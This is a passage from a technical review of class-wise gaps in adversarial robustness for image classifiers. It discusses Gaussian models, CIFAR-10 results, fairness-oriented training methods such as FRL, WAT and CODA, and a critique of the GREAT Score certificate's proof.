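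To explain why training would enlarge this gap, Xu and colleagues analyse two classes of equal size, each following a bell curve. One curve is wider, which makes its class harder to classify. The classifier is linear and its designer knows both curves exactly, so the result cannot come from a shortage of data or a failure of training.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single measurement x in place of a picture. Suppose the narrow class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the wide class has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses one threshold t, assigning everything below it to the narrow class and everything above it to the wide class. The error rates are

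narrow class: 1 − Φ((t + 1)/0.5)

wide class: Φ(t − 1).

The average error is lowest where the two curves have the same height. Setting the heights equal and taking logarithms gives 3t² + 10t + 3 = 2 ln 2, and the solution between the two means is t = −0.17. At this threshold the narrow class has an error rate of 4.8% and the wide class 12.1%.

Now suppose an attacker can shift any x by up to 0.5. The most damaging shift is always towards the other side of the threshold, so the best classifier under attack is the one that would be best without an attack if the means were −0.5 and +0.5. The equation becomes 3t² + 5t + 0.75 = 2 ln 2, and the threshold moves to t = 0.12.

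The threshold moves toward the wide class because a shift of 0.5 is one standard deviation for the narrow class but half of one for the wide class. After the shift, the narrow curve is about twice as high as the wide one at the old threshold. Moving the threshold to the right therefore gains more correct classifications in the narrow class than it loses in the wide class, until the heights are equal again.

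| Error rate | Narrow class | Wide class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, t = −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| No attack, t = 0.12 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Shifts of 0.5, t = −0.17 | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Shifts of 0.5, t = 0.12 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Robust training lowers the average error under attack by only 2.3 points, but it raises this error by 10 points for the wide class and lowers it by almost 15 for the narrow class. Because the training minimises an average, two classes that were about equally vulnerable end up 24 points apart.

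Xu and colleagues prove that the clean errors move in these directions in their model, in any number of dimensions, as long as one class is wider and the perturbations are smaller than the distance from each mean to the midpoint. In the model, the easy class's clean error falls, whereas in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 the clean error of every class rises. They therefore add many weak features that help to tell the classes apart but that an attacker can reverse. A robust classifier has to give up these features, so clean error rises for both classes, and it rises more for the wide class.

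The theory depends on one class being more spread out than the other. If both curves had the same width, the best threshold would be 0 with or without an attacker, and the classes would have equal errors. The model therefore shows only that robust training can widen a gap. It's also unclear how well the model describes CIFAR-10. Cats have a high error rate, but that could be because they resemble dogs rather than because they are more spread out in the model's sense.

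### Training against larger perturbations

If adversarial training widens the gap between classes, stronger training might widen it further. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) tested this in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* by varying the training radius, the largest perturbation allowed during training. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 with L∞ radii from 4/255 to 16/255, ran three attacks on each network with limits of 16/255 and 20/255, and calculated the variance of robust accuracy across classes. In all 18 combinations of network, attack and limit, average robust accuracy and the variance both rose with every increase in the training radius.

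For the smallest network under PGD with a limit of 16/255, average robust accuracy rose from 3.5% at the smallest training radius to 22.5% at the largest. The standard deviation between classes rose more slowly, from 3.2 to 11.3 points.

Ma and colleagues also give robust accuracies for four classes in one of the larger networks, in percent:

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes |
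|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 |

Here weak classes such as cats and deer become less robust as the average improves, and Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training sacrifices vulnerable classes to improve the rest.

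However, these figures come from FGSM, an attack that takes only one step along the gradient. Under PGD with the same limit, the average for the network trained at 4/255 is 3.3% instead of 28.9%, so almost nine-tenths of the pictures that seemed robust were not. The 12.0% for cats is probably much too high as well, and the apparent decline may not be real. The rise in variance is better supported, because it also appears under the stronger attacks. But one network's results need checking, because its figures for FGSM at 20/255 are almost identical to those for PGD at 16/255, which suggests a copying error.

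Ma and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes. For a fixed test attack size, the variance in robust accuracy between the classes increases with the training radius. In the simplest case they discuss, the two distributions are equally wide. A single threshold would then be equally accurate on both classes if they were equally common, so the difference must come from one class being rarer. That can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size.

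Their theorem directly comparing adversarial and ordinary training is less well supported. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, report that its proof skips a step that needs justification and relies on a false inequality. This criticism does not apply to the theorem about the training radius.

The results are less consistent across training methods than across training radii. The next table shows Tian and colleagues' results for the four methods on CIFAR-10. Each gap is the difference in robust accuracy between the best and worst class. Temperature-PGD, their version of PGD, rescales the network's outputs so that the attack still has a clear direction to follow when the confidences are nearly even.

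| Training method | Average, PGD | Gap, PGD | Average, Temperature-PGD | Gap, Temperature-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 52.1% | 46.3 | 51.8% | 46.8 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 51.1 | 54.6% | 53.8 |
| MART | 58.2% | 42.6 | 54.3% | 50.8 |
| HE | 60.7% | 44.8 | 50.4% | 54.1 |

A weak attack can make a network look both more robust and more equal across classes than it is. Under PGD, the two methods with the highest averages have the smallest gaps, which seems to contradict a trade-off. The stronger attack removes most of this advantage. HE, which looked most robust under PGD, drops to the lowest average and has the largest gap, with cats at 17.6%. Even under the stronger attack, though, the methods with higher averages don't always have larger gaps.

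### Rare classes and extreme values

Hu and colleagues extended the theory to classes of unequal size. They compared the best ordinary linear classifier with the best robust one and measured the gap in clean accuracy between the classes. When the two classes are bell curves of the same shape and equal size, robust training generally lowers the accuracy of both by the same amount, so no gap appears. If one class is rarer, the robust classifier always has a larger gap than the ordinary one.

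One example shows how large the effect can be. Each item has four strong features, with class means of −1 and +1, and 48 weak features, with class means of −0.5 and +0.5. The common class is about 7.4 times as frequent as the rare one. An ordinary classifier combines all 52 features and mislabels less than 0.1% of each class.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.75 can reverse the weak features, so the best robust classifier ignores them. In the worst case, the attack also leaves the strong features with means of only −0.25 and +0.25. With so little evidence left, the classifier relies heavily on one class being more common, and it mislabels half of the rare class even without an attack. Its error on the common class stays below 0.1%.

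The result doesn't hold for every kind of data. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. If one class is rare enough, both the ordinary and the robust classifier assign everything to the common class, so the gap is the same for both. If the class means are far enough apart, robust training narrows the gap.

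The experiments partly match the theory. On artificial data, handwritten digits and a cat-versus-dog task from CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the gap whenever one class was rarer. For the artificial data and the digits, the increase grew with the imbalance. For cats and dogs, the increase shrank almost to zero once one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the ordinary network already mislabelled nearly all of the rarer class.

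### Recent replications

Later experiments have found the same weak classes. In the 2025 results of *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, which proposes a remedy, cats and deer are still the CIFAR-10 classes most vulnerable to a 100-step PGD attack after standard adversarial training. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) concludes that adversarial training often increases the differences in error between classes, and presents a way to reduce them.

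*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a related effect for individual pictures. Leaving the hardest pictures out of adversarial training raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, while leaving out easy pictures lowered robust accuracy. This suggests that hard pictures can reduce average robustness, much as the wide class does in the Gaussian example. But a hard picture need not belong to a hard class, so these results are only indirect evidence about classes.

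### Gaps between men and women

One recent result seems to point the other way. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, studied Adult Income, a dataset of 45,222 individual records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their models didn't use sex as an input. For each model, they compared the share of men and the share of women it predicted to be high earners. The attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

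| Model and training | Gap without attack | Gap under attack | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 18.95 | 23.85 | 4.91 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 18.48 | 19.18 | 0.70 |
| Small neural network, ordinary | 18.64 | 24.22 | 5.58 |
| Small neural network, adversarial | 18.30 | 18.89 | 0.58 |

The attack widened the gap between classes. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of that increase for logistic regression and 89.5% for the neural network. It barely changed the gap that exists without an attack, which makes up most of the total gap.

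This doesn't contradict the findings about classes, because the two gaps measure different things. The class gap is the difference in the model's accuracy between high and low earners. Rivas and Frank's gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women, whether or not the prediction is right. If a larger share of men than women in the data had high incomes, a model that labelled everyone correctly would have a gap between men and women but no class gap. Labelling everyone a low earner would remove the gap between men and women, but the model's accuracy would be 100% for low earners and 0% for high earners.

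Even for protected groups, whether adversarial training widens the gap depends on the measure. Rivas and Frank also compared how often the models correctly identified high earners among men and women. For logistic regression without an attack, the rate for men was 12.2 points higher after ordinary training and 17.3 points higher after adversarial training. For the neural network, the gap rose from 8.0 to 8.7 points. These figures are averages of three runs with standard deviations of 4 to 5 points, so the increases may be due to chance. But they are in the opposite direction from the main result, and Rivas and Frank cite earlier work by Sooksatra and colleagues in which adversarial training increased another measure of unfairness on the same dataset.

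## Whether training can narrow the gap, and at what cost

The gap between classes has two common explanations. One is that the data make some classes hard. Cats look like dogs, so a small perturbation can turn one into the other whatever the training method. The other is that the gap comes from training all classes alike. Standard adversarial training minimises the average loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) over all pictures, so low losses on other classes can offset a high loss on cats. If so, an objective that gives weak classes more weight should narrow the gap.

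Both explanations can be true. Optimising an average favours one class over another only if the classes differ in some way, and the objective then affects how large the gap becomes. The practical disagreement is about how much the weakest class could improve with the same images, and how much the other classes would lose.

### Evidence on the cause

Cats score poorly in every CIFAR-10 model Shah and colleagues examined. This could be because no training method can protect them, or because they are only slightly harder to protect and the shared training objective enlarges the difference. The results fit both explanations because all the models learned from the same pictures and the usual training methods all minimise average loss. Separating the explanations requires an experiment that changes either the pictures or the training while keeping the other the same.

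Tian and colleagues retrained a network without dog pictures, after which many cat pictures withstood an attack that had previously made the network label them as dogs. This suggests that similar classes make each other vulnerable. But the attack had already worked on all of these cat pictures, so some would probably have withstood it on any retrained network. Retraining without an unrelated class, such as trucks, would show how much of the improvement comes from removing dogs in particular. Merging cats and dogs into one class would be another direct test.

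*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained nine classifiers with different numbers of classes on 10,000 images each, and robustness fell as the number of classes grew. It also fell when the classifiers were trained on all available images, so having fewer images per class can't be the whole reason. But these results are averages under FGSM, a weak attack, and they don't show whether similar classes reduce robustness more than dissimilar ones.

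Other evidence for similarity is indirect. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, an ordinary network represents cats as close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks. Under attack, a robust network most often confuses cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. *DAFA* (2024) finds that a class's accuracy depends on its distance from other classes, and that the nearest classes matter most for improving a hard class.

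A class can also be hard because its pictures vary a lot. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, studied accuracy without attacks. One standard ImageNet network correctly labelled every picture in its best class but only 16% in its worst. Hard classes had more varied features, the numbers a network uses internally to represent a picture. This fits the theory of Xu and colleagues, in which the class with more spread-out inputs loses most from robust training, although their theory doesn't address the spread of a trained network's features.

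If the data are responsible, classes that are hard to learn without attacks should also be hard to protect. Ahn examined this on CIFAR-100 in *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, using one small network design. The network learned "chair" steadily under both ordinary and adversarial training, while its accuracy on "fox" fluctuated. Robust accuracy for foxes stayed below 5% at every training radius up to 16/255, while for chairs it was within 15 percentage points of clean accuracy even at the largest radius. At a radius of 1/255, the network could fit the fox pictures it trained on, reaching more than 80% robust accuracy, but its robust accuracy on test foxes was 0%.

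Ahn concludes that how easily a class is learned from clean data strongly predicts its robustness. The evidence is mostly curves for individual classes, and a class could be hard to learn because it resembles other classes, varies widely or has faulty labels. The finding therefore suggests that the data matter but doesn't identify which property is responsible. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five. Seven groups, all of animals or people, averaged below 13% robust accuracy across Ahn's training methods, while the other 13 averaged above 19%. Foxes belong to one of these better groups, the medium-sized mammals, so a class's group doesn't determine how hard it is.

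Some pictures are adequate for ordinary training but almost useless for adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* compares networks trained on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training pictures with networks trained on the 10,000 easiest, ranked by how often a network got them wrong during training. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 77.6% for the hard set and 78.5% for the easy set. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 39.6% for the easy set but only 8.7% for the hard set, below the 10% expected from guessing. The hard pictures are very unevenly spread across the classes, so they probably contribute to the class gap.

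### Recent methods

The other kind of experiment keeps the pictures and changes the training. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* introduced one such method, CODA (Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training), in 2025. It uses distributionally robust optimization, which means training for the worst case over a range of data mixtures instead of the mixture in the training set. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set. CODA allows these shares to change by an amount that depends on a setting η, finds the mixture with the highest loss and trains on that. With K classes, the weight of class k is

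w_k = (1/K) × (1 + √η × (L_k − mean loss) / SD),

where L_k is the class's loss under attack and SD is the standard deviation of the class losses. Training with these weights amounts to minimising the mean loss plus √η × SD, so the objective directly penalises differences between classes.

This example uses Xu and colleagues' robust error rates in place of the losses. The error rate for cats is 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, and the rate for automobiles is 1.35 below it. If η is 0.3, the setting for the smaller network in the CODA experiments, cats get almost twice their normal weight and automobiles about a quarter of theirs. At 0.8, the setting for the larger network, cats get 2.6 times their normal weight and automobiles get −0.2 times theirs. A negative weight makes training increase the loss on automobiles, so the formula would narrow the gap partly by making the best class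 worse. The formula is also no longer a valid solution, because a share of a mixture can't be negative. Whether this happens in practice depends on the actual losses.

Reweighting methods that set weights from training results can also favour the wrong class. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that the worst class on the training images may not be the worst on the test images. Two earlier methods, FRL and FAAL, increased this mismatch.

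Jin and colleagues instead use the confusion matrix, a table in which each column lists the share of one true class's pictures that receive each wrong label under attack. The largest column total is the error of the worst class. They prove an upper limit on this error for new pictures. The limit depends partly on the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. They add a penalty on this norm to the training objective. Because error counts change in jumps, the penalty uses a smooth measure of error.

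Suppose an attack makes the network mistake 50% of cats for dogs, 30% of dogs for cats, and 10% of automobiles and trucks for each other. If there are no other errors, the spectral norm of the error matrix is 0.5, its largest entry, and training can lower it only if the network mistakes fewer cats for dogs. Real matrices have many overlapping errors, so the penalty acts on several confusions at once.

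The spectral norm can be a poor guide to the worst class's error. With ten classes, that error can be up to √10, or about 3.2, times the norm. Jin and colleagues report that the ratio never exceeded 1.16 in a million random matrices. But random entries tend to give every column a similar total, so the classes in these matrices hardly differ. If a network made errors only on cats, and mistook 5% of them for each of the other nine classes, the worst class's error would be 45% and the norm 0.15, a ratio of 3. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

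*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proposes softening each picture's label in proportion to how often the network has got the picture wrong, which is nearly the opposite of giving hard cases extra weight. For the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures, the target for the correct class falls from 100% to 50%, and the other nine classes share the rest equally. This is meant to keep the network from memorising pictures that don't help it generalise.

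After ordinary adversarial training with PGD, this method narrowed the gap, raising robust accuracy from 67.6% to 68.7% for the five easier classes and from 36.0% to 39.4% for the five harder ones (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). The gap widened with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the loss on clean pictures if an attack changes the network's confidences. The harder classes gained only 0.6 points while the overall average rose by 1.1, so the easier classes must have gained about 1.6. Both results are averages over five classes, so the weakest class may have done better or worse than the average.

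*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* also changes the labels. The network has to identify both an image's class and the transformation that produced the image, which should help it tell the class from the transformation. Zhu and colleagues' method requires a larger margin between the correct class and the other classes when the correct class has more varied features. On seven datasets, accuracy without attacks rose for hard classes and rose slightly for easy ones. This shows that the gap in accuracy without attacks can narrow without hurting the best classes, but it doesn't show that the robustness gap can narrow in the same way.

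### Earlier methods

The 2025 papers compare their results with several methods from 2020 to 2024. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), by Xu and colleagues, gives a class more weight when its error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. A second version also trains weak classes against larger perturbations to move the decision boundary farther from their pictures. Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA), from 2023, sets the attack strength for each class according to its robust accuracy on validation pictures, which are kept out of training. FAAL, from 2024, is a form of distributionally robust optimization, like CODA, but measures the distance between mixtures differently. It solves for the weights numerically and can improve an existing robust network in two epochs (passes through the training pictures), whereas Jin and colleagues ran FRL for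 80.

*WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) aims directly to improve results on the worst class. It treats training as a repeated game in which the program sets each class's weight before the next round of losses is computed. The weights follow a no-regret rule, which means that over many rounds the average result comes close to that of the best single choice of weights in hindsight.

At the start, every class has the same weight, and so does one extra term, the average loss over all pictures. The network trains for an epoch on the weighted sum of these losses. The program then attacks the validation pictures, measures the loss for each class and adds it to that class's running total, S_k. The new weight is

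w_k = exp(ηS_k) / (sum of exp(ηS_j) over all the classes and the average term).

Here η controls how fast the weights change. The cycle repeats until training ends, and the program then chooses the network from one epoch by its validation losses.

The following example has three classes and η = 0.1, with invented losses that stay the same for ten epochs at a time.

| | Cats | Dogs | Trucks | Average term |
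|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss in epochs 1–10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.47 |
| Weight after epoch 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Loss in epochs 11–20 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.47 |
| Weight after epoch 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

After ten epochs, cats have the largest weight because their losses add up to 20, compared with 16 for dogs and 8 for trucks. Over the next ten epochs, the extra weight lowers the loss on cats but raises it on dogs. By epoch 20, cats and dogs both have a total of 35, so their weights are equal, although dogs now have the higher loss. If that continues, dogs will soon have the larger weight. The average term keeps trucks in training even as their weight shrinks.

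Li and Liu prove a bound for WAT, but it does not guarantee that any single network protects every class. It takes the lowest loss that each class reaches in any epoch, and limits the highest of these values. Classes can reach their lowest losses in different epochs, so the bound could hold even if training alternated between networks that protected only cats and networks that protected only dogs.

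WAT's results depend heavily on η. A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES alone averaged 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 21.7% on its worst class. Using WAT with η at 0.01 lowered the average to 47.7% and raised the worst class to 22.6%. With η at 0.5, the figures were 44.0% and 31.1%.

### Gains for the worst class and losses for the rest

Jin and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each resulting model with AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. All figures are robust accuracies in percent. The ten classes are the same size, so the mean for the nine classes other than the worst can be calculated from the published figures as (10 × average − worst) / 9. This mean indicates whether the other classes lost accuracy on average when the worst class improved.

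| Training method | Average | Worst class | Mean of other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.4 | 12.9 | 51.2 |
| TRADES | 49.1 | 20.7 | 52.2 |
| CFA with PGD | 50.1 | 24.4 | 53.0 |
| CFA with TRADES | 50.1 | 26.5 | 52.7 |
| WAT with TRADES | 46.2 | 30.7 | 47.9 |
| FAAL with PGD | 49.1 | 33.7 | 50.8 |
| FAAL with TRADES | 48.5 | 33.6 | 50.1 |
| Confusion-matrix penalty, setting 1 | 49.9 | 33.8 | 51.7 |
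| Confusion-matrix penalty, setting 2 | 49.7 | 34.9 | 51.4 |

CFA raised the worst class without lowering the mean of the others, but it raised the worst class the least of the methods. WAT raised the worst class by 10 points over TRADES and lowered the other nine by more than 4 points on average. When FAAL was added to PGD, almost all of the gain was in the worst class. When it was added to TRADES, it raised the worst class but lowered the others by about 2 points. The confusion-matrix penalty did best overall. Compared with PGD, it raised the worst class by more than 20 points and the others slightly. Compared with TRADES, it raised the worst class by 13 or 14 points and lowered the others by less than one.

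*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports results for CODA under the same attack, with a small and a large network:

| Training method | Average, small | Worst, small | Other nine, small | Average, large | Worst, large | Other nine, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.0 | 18.8 | 50.1 | 47.5 | 22.3 | 50.3 |
| TRADES | 49.5 | 24.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 27.7 | 54.9 |
| FRL | 46.1 | 26.4 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.8 |
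| WAT | 46.8 | 30.9 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 30.3 | 52.3 |
| CODA | 46.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 33.4 | 52.0 |

On the small network, CODA raised the worst class by 13.5 points over PGD and lowered the other nine by 2. Most of the narrowing therefore came from improving the weakest classes, with large gains for cats and deer and slight losses for some of the best classes. On the large network, the other nine also gained compared with PGD but lost almost 3 points compared with TRADES. The trade-off was worse on STL-10, which has far fewer labelled training pictures. The worst class rose from 5.8% to 13.3% on that dataset, while the average fell from 33.9% to 29.5%.

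Comparisons between methods are less precise than they appear in the tables. Three groups tested FRL on the same large network design. Relative to TRADES, FRL lowered the worst class's robustness by 0.3 points in the CODA experiments, but raised it by 7.7 in Li and Liu's and 12.2 in Jin and colleagues'. Average robustness fell more consistently, by 2 to 3 points each time. A class with 1,000 test images and a score near 30% also has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so CODA's small lead over WAT on the small network could be due to chance.

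Some methods narrow the gap mainly by making most classes worse. When Li and Liu tested the cost-sensitive learning that Benz and colleagues proposed in 2020, the worst class rose from 21.7% to 29.2%, but the mean of the other nine fell from 51.6% to 41.6%. Other methods can hurt even the worst class, which they are meant to help. In the CODA experiments on SVHN, balance adversarial training lowered the average from 47.3% to 24.6% and the worst class from 31.9% to 15.8%.

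The worst class rose from 12.9% to 34.9% with the same pictures and network design, so the data alone can't explain the gap. But the data matter too, since the worst class was still 15 points below the average. Those 15 points aren't necessarily a limit set by the data, because better methods might narrow the gap further. More training pictures don't remove the gap either. Jin and colleagues also applied their penalty to a network trained on a million generated pictures, which averaged 61.0% with a worst class at 33.8%. Two epochs with the penalty raised the worst class to 37.8% and lowered the average to 60.5%.

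### Datasets with more classes

The gains have been much smaller on CIFAR-100. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the worst class scored 1% with PGD or TRADES and between 2% and 4% with the remedies. Each class has only 100 test images, so the largest gain was three more images classified correctly. For this reason, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the robust accuracy of the weakest 10% of classes instead of the single worst class.

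Low starting accuracy also distorts measures that combine gains and losses. Li and Liu subtract the relative loss in average accuracy from the relative gain in the worst class's accuracy. By this measure, WAT scores 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 1.97 on CIFAR-100, but the higher score reflects a rise in the worst class's accuracy from only 1% to 3%.

In Ahn's results, FRL narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes mostly by lowering robust accuracy on the best class. Compared with TRADES, the best class fell from 67% to 59%, while the worst rose from 0% to 1%. The standard deviation between classes fell from 16.4 to 13.9 points, and average robust accuracy fell from 19.6% to 15.9%. CFA left the worst class at 0% with both PGD and TRADES. With PGD, it narrowed the spread slightly but lowered the average by 4.4 points. With TRADES, it raised the average by 1.2 points but widened the spread.

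## Whether the class scores are guarantees

A class score in the GF-Score is an average of local scores, so it is a guarantee only if the local scores are. Li and colleagues falsely claim that each local score is a certified radius for its picture. Their proof fails at its last step, a simple example contradicts the theorem, and their own attack results contradict the claim for individual pictures.

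### The gap in the proof

The proof requires a limit on how fast the margin can change as the picture changes. An earlier method, CLEVER, estimates this limit from samples near each picture. Li and colleagues point out that an estimate does not give a certified radius.

The limit of about 0.80 instead comes from the theorem about averages over Gaussian noise. It holds even for a function with jumps, because averaging smooths them out. However, it applies only to shifts in the quantity to which the noise is added.

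Li and colleagues' generator G turns Gaussian random numbers z into a picture G(z), so the margin on a generated picture is a function of z. The theorem therefore limits the effect of shifting the random numbers:

the average margin over G(z + u) changes by at most 0.80 × the length of u.

The proof, however, goes on to assert a different statement:

the average margin over G(z) + δ changes by at most 0.80 × the length of δ.

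Here δ is a perturbation of the finished picture. An attacker changes the pixels of a given picture, whereas shifting the random numbers produces a different picture, perhaps of another cat. The proof does not connect these two kinds of change. The network can respond as abruptly as before to a change in the pixels, because the averaging is over the random numbers, not the pixels.

The second statement would not be enough even if it were true. It uses the same δ for every picture, but an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each one. And a positive average margin shows only that some pictures still get the right label. At most, the statement would show that no single perturbation shorter than the GREAT Score makes the classifier mislabel every picture.

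A small example shows that the theorem itself is wrong. Suppose each picture is a single pixel with a value between 0 and 1. The generator turns negative random numbers into 0.49, which belongs to class A, and positive ones into 0.51, which belongs to class B. The network's boundary is at 0.5, and its outputs change so steeply there that it gives the right class a confidence of 0.999 and the other 0.001. Every local score is then 1.25, so the GREAT Score is too. But a change of just over 0.01 to any picture changes the network's prediction, so the supposed lower bound is about 125 times the true distance.

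The constant 1.253 would be correct for a classifier that averages the network's confidences over many copies of a picture, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to every pixel value. Multiplying the margin between those averages by 1.253 would give a valid radius for the averaged classifier, for much the same reason that randomized smoothing works. Li and colleagues instead run the network once on each clean picture and attribute the radius to the network itself.

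The theorem is even less relevant to the class profiles of Shah and colleagues, which probably describe official test pictures. No generator made those pictures, so there are no Gaussian random numbers to average over. Shah and colleagues list limitations of the certificate, including that the lower bound may be loose when a network's confidences are poorly calibrated. A loose lower bound is too low, but these scores can also be too high.

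Li and colleagues presented the GREAT Score at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. There appears to be no published critique of the proof.

### Changing the score without changing the network

The temperature gives a second argument that doesn't depend on the details of the proof. A network's raw outputs are divided by the temperature before softmax turns them into confidences. This never changes which class comes first, so every picture stays exactly as far from the decision boundary as before. The score, however, can change a great deal. For two classes with raw outputs of 2 and 1, the local score is:

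| Temperature | Margin | Local score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 1.25 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the score of every correctly labelled picture approaches 1.253. The theorem allows low temperatures, since it only requires confidences between 0 and 1. If it were true, every correctly labelled picture would be at least 1.253 from the boundary in every network.

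At low temperatures, the GREAT Score is close to 1.253 times clean accuracy and contains almost no information about robustness. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench's list, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, would score almost 1.19, while a robust network with the average clean accuracy of 87.49% could score at most 1.10.

Temperature can also change which class is weakest. Suppose a network labels every picture in class A correctly, with a lead of 1 in the raw outputs, and 80% of those in class B correctly, with a lead of 3. The two-class formula gives class A a score of 0.58 and class B 0.91 at a temperature of 1, but 1.25 and 1.00 at a temperature of 0.1.

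With the sigmoid, which Shah and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature can reduce a picture's score, because two positive outputs both move towards a confidence of 1. Here too, the score depends on the temperature, which has no effect on the network's decisions.

### A check against published figures

The attack results in Li and colleagues' paper allow a direct test of whether the scores are guarantees. They tune the scores by applying a sigmoid and then a softmax with an adjustable temperature. This raises the mean score of Rebuffi_extra, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy, from 0.507 to 1.216. They report that 87.20% of generated images withstood AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5.

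These two figures are incompatible with the certificate. Let p be the share of pictures with a local score of 0.5 or less. No other picture can score above 1.253, so

1.216 ≤ 0.5p + 1.253(1 − p),

which means that p is at most about 5%, or 25 of the 500 pictures. If the scores were certified radii, AutoAttack could not have succeeded on any of the others. But the network failed on 12.8%, or 64 pictures. At least 39 pictures therefore had a supposedly certified radius above 0.5 and still fell to a perturbation no longer than 0.5.

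Li and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated from their published averages. The calculation assumes that both averages describe the same pictures. They give both for 500 generated CIFAR-10 pictures, and they state that the timing comparison between the GREAT Score and AutoAttack used the same 500. Even if the samples differed, that would be unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the gap between 5% and 12.8% is about five times the sampling error of the attack result.

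The same calculation gives a contradiction for ten of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. It is inconclusive for the other seven because their calibrated averages are too low.

This refutes the claim that each local score is a certified radius. It doesn't by itself refute the claim about averages, because the pictures that withstood the attack could be far enough from the boundary to make up for the rest. Li and colleagues note that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 1.859 to fool Rebuffi_extra, which is more than the calibrated score. The average perturbation also exceeds the calibrated score for the other 16 models.

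An earlier version of the paper makes this evidence less convincing. At a workshop in 2022, Li and colleagues reported average perturbations of 0.55 to 0.65 for the same 17 models, using the same attack with fewer steps and a different step size. The calibrated scores are all higher, from 0.909 to 1.216. The smallest perturbation that fools a network can't be longer than one that an attack has found, so if the 2022 attack succeeded on every picture, the calibrated scores overstate even the average distance.

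The uncalibrated scores do not conflict with these attack results. They may be below the true distance for many pictures, but only because the default temperature happens to make them small enough.

### What the original tests support

Li and colleagues' main direct evidence for the certificate is the test on 20 pictures, in which every local score was smaller than the perturbation that an attack found. Twenty pictures are too few to support a claim about every picture. If 5% of all pictures violated the bound, a random sample of 20 would include none of them 36% of the time. All 20 results came from Rebuffi_extra, so they provide little evidence about weaker models.

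The other evidence is the agreement with RobustBench's ranking, a correlation of 0.66 before calibration and 0.90 after it. This agreement can't show that a score is a lower bound, since multiplying every score by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged. It could still show that the score is useful for comparing models, but RobustBench attacks official test pictures, while these scores come from generated ones. When Li and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on generated pictures, the correlation was only 0.37 before calibration and 0.69 after it.

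The GREAT Score paper argues that the two measures need not agree, because the GREAT Score measures margins and AutoAttack measures accuracy at one fixed perturbation limit. AutoAttack's own ranking also changes with the limit, but only slightly. The rankings at limits of 0.3 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.95.

The calibrated result also depends on how the outputs become confidences. Li and colleagues tried four methods, each with its best temperature:

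| Conversion to confidences | Correlation with RobustBench |
|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature | −0.50 |
| Sigmoid with temperature | 0.71 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with temperature | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax with temperature | 0.90 |

All four methods satisfy the theorem's conditions, but two of them tend to rank more robust models lower. Li and colleagues adopted the last method because it gave the best result, so the 0.90 is partly due to that selection. A new set of models would be a fairer test.

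### Calibration from clean accuracy

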